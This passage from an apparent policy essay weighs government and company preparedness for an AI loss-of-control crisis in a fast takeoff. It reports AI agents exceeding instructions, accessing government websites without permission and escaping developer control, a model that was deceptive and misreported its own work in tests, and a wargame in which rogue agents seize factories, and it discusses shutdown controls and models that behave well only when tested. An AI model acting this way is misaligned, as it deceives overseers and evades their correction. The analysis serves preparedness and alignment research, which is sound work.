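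An automatic trigger lets a machine both detect a problem and respond to it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares such circuit breakers to the rules that halt trading in a falling stock market and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers can design them to reset quickly, so that a false alarm does less harm. He recommends them for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. They are least helpful against a deliberate AI takeover, because a system that resists control would adapt to whatever people did. In that case he wants officials to escalate step by step and keep checking the facts. That takes time, and he accepts that some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions.

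Security also has to be in place before the first warning. The most important thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a company with secure weights can delay the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, but delay achieves nothing if a foreign state has already stolen the weights. Gruetzemacher would extend this approach to infrastructure by giving power plants physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and by requiring autonomous machines to have cryptographic authorisation before they act. He argues that such measures could make recovery possible, though extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, since officials are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that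 people can survive it.

### Earlier warning

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, with models that nobody outside had used. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They propose that companies give governments and auditors standard figures on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would also improve estimates of $r$, the returns to research effort. A more intrusive option is to place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

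Reporting deadlines matter more as the window shrinks. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is a quarter of a two-month window. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting this to 48 hours. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Neither recommendation is law yet.

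In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It too allows 15 days for incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes a more serious gap: the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill as written would probably not have applied to that incident, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. It also would not apply to automated research on models a company keeps to itself.

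Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, make information central to a strategy they call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Building the necessary expertise takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably miss its chance. If an agency starts collecting reports now, its staff will know how to interpret them and keep them secret by the time they matter. The burden on companies can be small. A federal rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

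### Decisions made in advance

An if-then commitment settles in advance what a company will do if a model reaches a certain threshold. For instance, a company might commit to tightening security or pausing once a model can carry out a certain share of AI research alone. Several leading AI companies have voluntarily made such commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes their weaknesses. Companies set different thresholds, outsiders can't reliably confirm that a company has crossed one, and competition puts pressure on companies to abandon restraint. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Governments could make conditional rules harder to drop by writing them into law, but they would still need people who can check whether a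 model has reached the threshold.

Laws can adapt faster if an agency can update them. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill and many months, whereas an agency with authority to define a "frontier model" could have acted much sooner. The drawback is that unelected officials would make more of the important decisions.

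International agreements are usually slower still, so Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting them before a crisis. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and wording, using modules that governments could adapt to the actual emergency. Existing bodies would handle enforcement where possible. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A draft led by the United States was ready years earlier, which sped up the agreement once governments were willing.

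A draft saves the time it takes to write an agreement, but the years of waiting also show that it cannot make governments want one. Chatham House would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and how to share costs, until governments approve the agreement, and arguments over these could easily take up a 12-month window. Plans that an organisation can activate on its own authority avoid this problem. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

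### People and equipment to carry out the decision

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity. They might not know where the system was running. If the data centre's operator refused to cooperate, getting a court order would take time. Backup generators could keep the system running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

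Their analysis concerns AI systems in everyday use, which can run at many small sites. Automated research on the scale of an intelligence explosion would need large data centres, so officials could probably find it more easily. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work out in advance, with data-centre operators and AI companies, how to pause specific research workloads, which would be far less drastic than cutting the power.

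Governments also lack people who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock propose a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, recommends standby teams of experts who could move into government jobs at short notice. She also wants civil servants to have advanced AI tools. Otherwise, companies will speed up with each new generation of AI while the agencies that oversee them do not. In 2025, private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as those of public employers. She blamed the government's slow adoption partly on outdated computer systems and complicated purchasing rules. Better tools could speed up all three steps of a response, and unlike most forms of preparation, they would improve as AI did.

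These tools could also make an agency dependent on the companies it regulates, or on AI systems that somebody has secretly shaped to serve a political agenda. Vaintrob thinks starting gradually is safer than rushing to adopt them after a future crisis, when agencies would have less time for testing.

Governments appear to be better at monitoring AI risks than at responding to incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information and found that 16 had stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risks, about 40% had them for responding to incidents, and only five had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. These figures are only a rough guide, because public documents can omit secret plans and make weak ones look strong. But if the figures are right, many countries resemble the government in the example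 that prepared its early warning and still took 19 months.

### When a response needs everything at once

Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They used a method from defence planning, in which planners collect many different crises and look for abilities that are useful across them, rather than predicting the most likely crisis. The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for scenarios with every combination. For loss of control, they varied whether few or many actors had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had already started to improve itself. This produced 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). They wanted variety because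 a narrow set of scenarios leads to narrow plans. The US government's list of emergency capabilities, for example, was based on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

The team also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For every scenario, a rater asks whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in the time available, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores, on three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would cause.

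So far they have rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises, where existing institutions could meet some of the need. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, whereas biological scenarios required few.

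If a response needs 12 capabilities, the value of a grant for one of them depends on the other 11. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that all 12 work is about 1 in 4,000, and a grant that makes one of them certain raises it to only about 1 in 2,000. If the other 11 each have a 95% chance instead, the same grant raises the chance of success from 28% to 57%. Both grants double the chance of success, but the second adds more than a thousand times as many percentage points.

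This is the opposite of the logarithmic pattern in the previous section, in which the first dollars do the most good. Here a small grant achieves little until somebody closes the last gap. An early grant isn't wasted if others later pay for the rest, but a fast takeoff leaves them less time, and only a legislature can close some gaps. A small funder might do best to look for a country or a type of crisis with only one or two gaps left, or to get commitments from other funders first. The problem is less severe if missing capabilities weaken a response rather than ruin it, or if one competent agency can provide several of them.

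The evidence that responses are all-or-nothing is weak. The team that built the scenarios also rated the capabilities, without a panel of outside experts, and each capability received at most two ratings. The figure of 12 is the maximum for any scenario, not the average, and the method probably pushes it up. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the more severe ones. They also counted a capability as indispensable if the response would fail without other measures that depended on that capability. But 52 capabilities have no ratings yet, and some of those may be indispensable too. Mengesha and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration of the method and do not hold strongly to the results. A funder can reasonably conclude that some responses may need many capabilities at once, but not that 12 grants would make any particular country ready.

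The pilot also compared several ways a government might set priorities, such as avoiding harm to third parties or insuring against only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed AI systems ranked first, at 32%. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. These steps cost little, and a good lead institution could make many of the other capabilities work better.

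### Stale plans and abused powers

Plans can be out of date by the time they are needed. The British government ranked pandemic influenza first on its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In a fast takeoff, plans would become outdated much sooner. If five weeks brought as much progress as a year does today, as the central estimates of $r$ suggest could happen, a plan that officials reviewed once a year would miss about ten years of progress at today's pace between reviews.

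Mengesha and colleagues reply that governments should prepare capabilities useful in many scenarios and review them whenever events pass agreed signposts. Some preparations also go out of date slowly. Legal authority to enter a data centre, for example, stays useful whatever the models inside can do, while a test for one dangerous skill may be obsolete within months. Reviews and updates cost money every year, so a funder should include them in the plan's cost.

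Winter and Bullock prefer general capacity to detailed rules because they think governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. That is probably good advice for a 12-month window, since officials can use the capacity once they see what has gone wrong, but a two-month window leaves them no time to work out how to use it. The rules and triggers that act fastest also depend most on predictions the government made years earlier. Circuit breakers that reset easily reduce the harm from a wrong prediction, but they do not help with a danger that nobody thought of.

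Governments can also abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave a major expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for its legal position in contract negotiations. They admit that in a real emergency people might want officials to be able to take such steps, for instance forcing a company to change a model.

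They answer that most preparation is hard to abuse. An agency that is very good at evaluating AI models is unlikely to threaten anyone's freedom. They would guard against the remaining danger through oversight by elected politicians and laws barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They also argue that a well-informed government will need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency, which is plausible but untested. However, leaving out emergency powers may slow the response. In the invented example, the government with early warning and trained staff but no new legal powers missed the 12-month window by a month. The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock support could reduce that delay, provided someone had foreseen the right conditions.

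Chatham House would keep emergency powers but limit them. They would take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, and courts would set their boundaries. California's panel has proposed something similar. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the company could seek a temporary injunction in the meantime. Leaving the review until afterwards makes the decision much faster, but a wrongly halted model would stay halted until officials or a judge lifted the order.

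## How fast institutions have acted in real and simulated emergencies

In the previous section, one hypothetical government took 24 months to respond to a dangerous AI project and another took four. Real institutions have sometimes acted within a day and sometimes talked for more than twelve years without agreeing on a rule. They were fastest when somebody already had the power to act and the harm was obvious, and slowest when any single participant could block a decision.

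| Action | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank's loan to the insurer AIG | Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | Loan announced, September 16, 2008 | Less than 0.1 |
| US bank rescue law | Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | Signed, October 3, 2008 | 0.6 |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Virus genome published, January 10, 2020 | US authorisation, December 18, 2020 | 11 |
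| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |
| EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Rules apply, December 2027 | 79 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks begin, 2014 | Decision to start drafting, November 2026 | About 150 |

### AI rules made in ordinary times

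The EU took 32 months to agree on its AI Act and another seven to bring it into force, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect six months after that. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, so negotiators had to settle the rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest of the act.

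Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to follow in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it came into force about eight months later, on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU can evidently legislate faster when it faces a deadline, although a delay is easier to agree on than a new obligation.

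For a fast takeoff, this delay matters less than its length suggests. The rules for the largest general-purpose models, including reporting duties, stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same regulation gave the European AI Office the power to open investigations, demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for the AI systems it supervises. In an emergency, the Office should need far less time to use these powers than the EU needed to create them.

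California moved faster, taking about nine months to get SB 53 from introduction to signature and three more to bring it into force. The law requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the state had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from the start of that attempt, the whole effort took 23 months. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws.

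California's response to the incidents of 2026 gives a better idea of how fast it acts under pressure. On September 9, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one of which makes registration compulsory only from January 2029. Nine days later, amid alarm over AI agents acting without permission, he issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also convened the expert panel that proposed emergency shutdown powers on November 18. Four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, California had some earlier deadlines and the panel's recommendations, but no new power to stop a model.

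The UN talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, have moved even more slowly. Countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The forum works by consensus, so any country can block a proposal. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, where 166 countries voted in December 2024 to take up the issue and three voted against. Human Rights Watch blames the deadlock on a few military powers that are investing in such weapons, above all India, Israel, Russia and the United States (*UN*, 2025).

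Most of those 150 months therefore passed because countries were unwilling to agree. Better drafting or more diplomats would have saved little of that time, and would probably save little in talks about halting AI development, which would also need the consent of the leading countries. The EU and California figures are a better guide to how long lawmaking takes once most participants want a law. Even those figures are biased towards success, because they leave out bills that failed. On the other hand, legislatures made all these rules in ordinary times, and they can move much faster in a crisis.

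### Emergencies in which governments acted within days

The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG $85 billion under an emergency power dating from 1932. Three days later the Treasury guaranteed money-market funds, drawing on a reserve Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. Buying the banks' bad assets required a new law. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill on September 29, and share prices fell sharply. The House passed an amended version on October 3, and the president signed it that day.

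In April 2008 Treasury staff wrote a contingency plan, known as "break the glass", under which the government would buy $500 billion of mortgage assets. The plan gave officials a starting point in September, but it was partly wrong. Eleven days after Congress passed the bailout law, the Treasury announced that it would use some of the money to buy shares in the banks instead. The law was broad enough that officials could do this without going back to Congress in the middle of a panic.

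Chatham House similarly concludes from several crises, including this one and COVID-19, that governments usually use existing mechanisms rather than invent new ones. England's first COVID-19 lockdown, for instance, relied on a public-health act from 1984.

The rescue law came 18 days after Lehman failed, but almost 14 months after the first public sign of trouble. In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets. The first usable sign of an AI emergency may be just as ambiguous, so the 18 days don't show that governments could deal with one that quickly.

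The rescue was also simple to carry out, because it moved money through existing banks that wanted it. The same was true of much of the roughly $2 trillion relief package that Congress passed in March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But to halt an AI project, officials would need people who can tell whether a company has really stopped, and the company might resist.

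The largest difference is what prompted the response. Congress acted after Lehman had failed and the markets had fallen, when the damage was visible and still partly reversible. A misaligned AI system could have reasons to hide the damage until nobody could reverse it. The 18 days Congress took would also be a long time in an intelligence explosion. At ten times today's pace, AI would make about six months' worth of progress in that time.

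### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

A company can act without a legislative vote. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

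OpenAI found the problem, made the decision and carried it out before the planned launch. It had advantages that governments lack, since it owned the model, its own staff ran the tests, and nobody outside had to agree. The default also favoured caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and again before public release, so it stays where it is until somebody approves it. Under most governments, a release goes ahead unless an official finds a reason and a legal power to stop it.

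The case is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because stopping set OpenAI back fairly little. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had also resumed training by then, after cutting off the models' internet access. If AI were progressing ten times as fast, a two-month delay would put a company behind its rivals by 20 months of progress at today's pace. Its managers would also know that their rivals were making the same calculation.

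The OpenAI case has two other limits. First, a company that holds back a release can still use the model for its own research, so the pause in training is the more relevant precedent. Second, the tests caught a model that misbehaved while OpenAI was watching. They would be less useful against one that behaved well only during tests, and improving them is a task for alignment research.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is strongest for future cases, because OpenAI and its competitors remain free to release a dangerous model when the choice is harder than it was in September. A government could require the same review by law and keep most of the speed, provided its evaluators could run the tests as quickly as OpenAI did.

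### What players could not do in simulated AI emergencies

Nobody has yet had to manage an attempted AI takeover, so the closest evidence of how governments would respond comes from games. RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises in which players advise the US president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups of 11 to 14 people played department heads at a National Security Council meeting.

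In the first half of the simulation, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide, had begun taking over factories, and did not communicate.

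The players first got stuck on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They could not do both, and acting on the wrong answer would have made the right response harder. They found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

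The four groups also lacked the means to carry out their decisions. All of them wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they did not know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable, or how to reach their manufacturers, some of which were abroad. They wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the phone and computer networks that any response would depend on. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. By the second half, many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible.

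Much of what the players asked for is ordinary preparedness: a response plan, backup systems, secure communications and a private channel to Beijing. But they also wanted to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, trace its origin and work out what it was trying to do. A government can hire people to do this only if somebody has developed the methods, and understanding a model's aims is a central problem of alignment research. In this scenario, funding institutions alone would have left the players uncertain about their opponent.

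The game is an imperfect guide to how a real government would respond. The players included former deputy secretaries and serving officials, but only 17 of the 50 were current or former government staff, and one group had a single official among 12 people. Officials who had worked together for years and had their staffs to support them might do better. The script also made detection easy by revealing the culprit after a week, whatever the players did. The game did not measure how long any step would take or test whether the capabilities players asked for would have helped. Smith and colleagues plan to give future groups some of those capabilities and observe what changes. The results would be much more useful to a funder than another list of needs.

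The designers also chose a severe scenario. It begins after agents have already spread around the world, which will make almost any government look helpless, and it skips the months in which a company might have caught the problem. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence over the findings.

Other exercises point to different gaps. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND game about AI and biological weapons in which the proposed capabilities included disease surveillance, early warning and better intelligence on who had obtained dangerous AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025.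 It urges governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary. Games are good for finding plans that conflict and tasks that nobody is responsible for, but they cannot establish how likely a crisis is or how many months a grant would save.

### Measured returns on disaster preparedness

Research on natural disasters provides an actual rate of return on preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used county-level data to test whether US counties suffered less disaster damage after the federal government had spent more on preparing them. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

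The exact ratio is uncertain because the government does not hand out preparedness money at random, and a county that applies for it may be taking other precautions too. The National Institute of Building Sciences used a different method in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2005), estimating the losses that particular federal grants had avoided, and found savings of about $4 per dollar spent. Either figure would make preparedness a good investment for a government.

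Neither can be used to compare a dollar spent on governance with one spent on alignment. Storms and floods return to the same places, so a storm shelter or a raised house can protect people or property several times, and researchers can see which measures worked. The first AI takeover attempt might be the only one. Engineers also know how high a flood is likely to rise, while an AI attempting a takeover could look for ways around the defenses. Most importantly, the $15 is a return in property saved, and flood data can't convert it into a lower chance of takeover.

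A second result in the same study probably applies better to AI. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, so politicians have little reason to spend on preparation even when it works. If voters treat AI the same way, governments will underfund preparedness until something goes badly wrong, and the field will stay neglected enough for a private dollar to matter. The incentive to neglect preparedness could be weaker for AI at present, because the incidents of 2026 have drawn attention to the subject before any catastrophe.

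### Two preparations for a pandemic

COVID-19 tested preparation against a new danger, which is closer to the AI case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 10, 2020. Within three days, the US National Institutes of Health and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, 66 days after the genome was published, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on December 18. The fastest any new vaccine had been developed before then was about four years, for mumps.

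The design took days because the research was already done. Scientists studying MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had worked out by 2017 how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna's method also let it make a new vaccine by changing the genetic sequence, without building a new production process. None of these researchers had predicted COVID-19, but the virus that caused it happened to belong to a family they had studied.

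Preparation did much less for the rest of the schedule. Nine of the 11 months came after the first injection, while researchers tracked which volunteers caught the disease and regulators waited for the results. The US government saved some time by paying for manufacture before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production and testing ran at the same time. An AI response could also overlap steps, for example by sending inspectors to a data centre while lawyers prepare the order. But some waiting will remain, and if AI progress is fast enough, even a response cut from years to 11 months will be too late.

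Britain had also prepared, mainly for influenza. Its 2011 pandemic strategy focused on coping with an outbreak that officials assumed they could not stop. In 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved about 950 people and found that the country's plans and capacity were not good enough. Officials had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that the government had all but abandoned the 2011 strategy the first time it was tested.

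AI planners could repeat both mistakes. A government might rehearse a loss of control, write down the gaps and fail to fix them. It might also prepare for the kind of AI failure that seems most likely today. The British risk assessment may not do even that, because it leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

One part of the influenza work did prove useful. After Exercise Cygnus, officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic and put it aside. In March 2020 they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. The act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly and relaxed the rules for registering deaths, measures that would be needed in any severe pandemic.

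## What fast takeoff does to the value of alignment funding

Moderna could design its COVID-19 vaccine within days because scientists had already worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of a related virus, and the same method worked on the new one. Early alignment research might help in the same way. A company that knows how to make a model behave as intended can use the method in its next training run, without waiting for a legislature to act. The value of an early alignment dollar in a fast takeoff depends on whether the research still applies to the systems that appear, and on how much more research people or AI systems could do once the takeoff had begun.

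### Why early money may count for more

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the basic argument in 2014. In a slow takeoff, they expected people throughout society to see the danger coming and to support safety work at least as widely as they support work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then become hundreds of times larger. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this, so the world would have to rely mostly on earlier research. Extra work is more valuable when little is being done, so they advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs.

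Logarithmic returns make this effect very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world will have spent $2 billion on alignment by the end of a fast takeoff but $200 billion by the end of a slow one. The next dollar is then worth 100 times as much in the fast case. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, it accounts for about 92% of the dollar's expected benefit.

One objection is that success may be so unlikely in a fast takeoff that extra research is wasted. According to a reply in the discussion of the 2014 essay, this possibility calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The same uncertainty makes logarithmic returns plausible.

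A fast takeoff would also cut short preparedness work, so a funder who favours alignment needs a further reason to think alignment research will keep more of its value than plans, staff and legal powers will.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a funder who can influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slower one. A technical researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because that is where the research matters most, but someone choosing an overall strategy should not, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled on the brain, which would probably be hard to understand and control, and therefore a bad system to have in a fast takeoff. But if its workings were too opaque for it to improve itself quickly, a fast takeoff would be less likely, and it might be the better system to build on balance.

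### Who else would do the research

The size of the total also depends on who else pays for alignment research. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, argued that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe end up doing most of the research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults first, and companies work on them for commercial reasons, so a funder has to predict which problems companies will neglect. Shlegeris came to think, for instance, that companies would use simple versions of some well-known safety ideas anyway, such as having AI systems argue against each other so a person can judge their answers.

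One critic replied that companies would fix only the faults that customers notice. Training a model on people's approval rewards answers that look good, so it can hide a problem instead of removing it, and the danger might never become obvious even in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris answered that people would notice slight misalignment in products they used every day, and that small disasters would alert them to the larger risk. Another critic doubted that commercial fixes would be much use later. A company might get a self-driving car to drive properly with a thousand small corrections, few of which would help align a different kind of system. Others pointed out that, on a broad definition of alignment, people with no particular fear of catastrophe were already doing most of the research.

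Events since then partly support both sides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describes a series of incidents this year, involving all the leading companies, in which AI agents slipped out of their developers' control. The incidents made the danger much more visible before any takeoff. But standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, so serious problems can still stay hidden.

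If a fast takeoff began now, more companies would therefore be working on alignment than Shlegeris assumed in his fast case. If the total in the invented example were $10 billion instead of $2 billion, the next dollar would be worth 20 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, instead of 100 times. That difference is still large, but it applies only to problems that companies leave alone. Money for fixing faults that already embarrass them in public probably adds much less.

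### Research on the wrong kind of system

Early researchers have to guess what advanced AI will be like, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness. They think that researchers who could see the real system during a slow takeoff might do work several times as valuable. Nearsightedness makes alignment funding less valuable relative to funding for preparations that don't depend on the AI's design, such as the legal authority to enter a data centre. It isn't a reason to stop concentrating on fast takeoffs, because early work is nearsighted however fast the takeoff is.

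The problem is smaller if AI arrives soon. Forethought expects that a superintelligent system built within a few years would probably be made with today's methods, which train models on human text and then adjust their behaviour. A fast takeoff could still replace those methods, since the software advances driving it could include entirely new approaches to AI, as Chan and colleagues note. At ten times today's pace, researchers might have a few weeks to adapt their findings to each new approach. Early grants are probably safest if they fund work on aligning the first generation of AI systems able to do research unaided. These systems will resemble current models more closely than later ones will, and they may help to align their successors.

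### Research that has to happen in sequence

More money can pay for many experiments at once, but some research has to wait for earlier results. For example, a problem might require 400 person-years of experiments, which any number of people can share, and four theoretical steps that take nine months each, with each building on the last. With 100 researchers, the experiments take four years. Doubling the staff cuts this to two years, but the theory, done at the same time, still takes three, so the project finishes only one year sooner, and doubling the staff again saves no more time.

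If takeoff starts in two years and lasts a few months, this project can't be finished in time on any budget. If it starts in four years, the project can succeed only if somebody begins work on the theory within about the next year. Money for sequential research is therefore unusually valuable early and may suddenly become worthless. Experiments on how existing models behave are easier to divide among many people than work on the basic concepts, which sometimes has to wait for a new generation of researchers to see the problem differently.

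AI systems might think through a theoretical step much faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for some other steps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticises economic models in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. In his model, effective research is limited by either the number of researchers or the tools for dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer. New AI researchers don't need years of education and can share code and notes immediately, so he expects automation to raise the limit on effective research a great deal, but not infinitely.

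These limits would also slow research on AI capabilities. If they were severe in both fields, takeoff would be slower and alignment researchers would have more time. The situation would be dangerous if companies found a way to split capability research into parallel tasks but alignment research still had to proceed in sequence. There is some reason to expect this, because a capability researcher can usually run a benchmark to learn whether a change has worked. But some alignment failures might appear only after an AI agent has been working for days, and researchers could need many long runs to see them reliably.

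### Hiring during a takeoff

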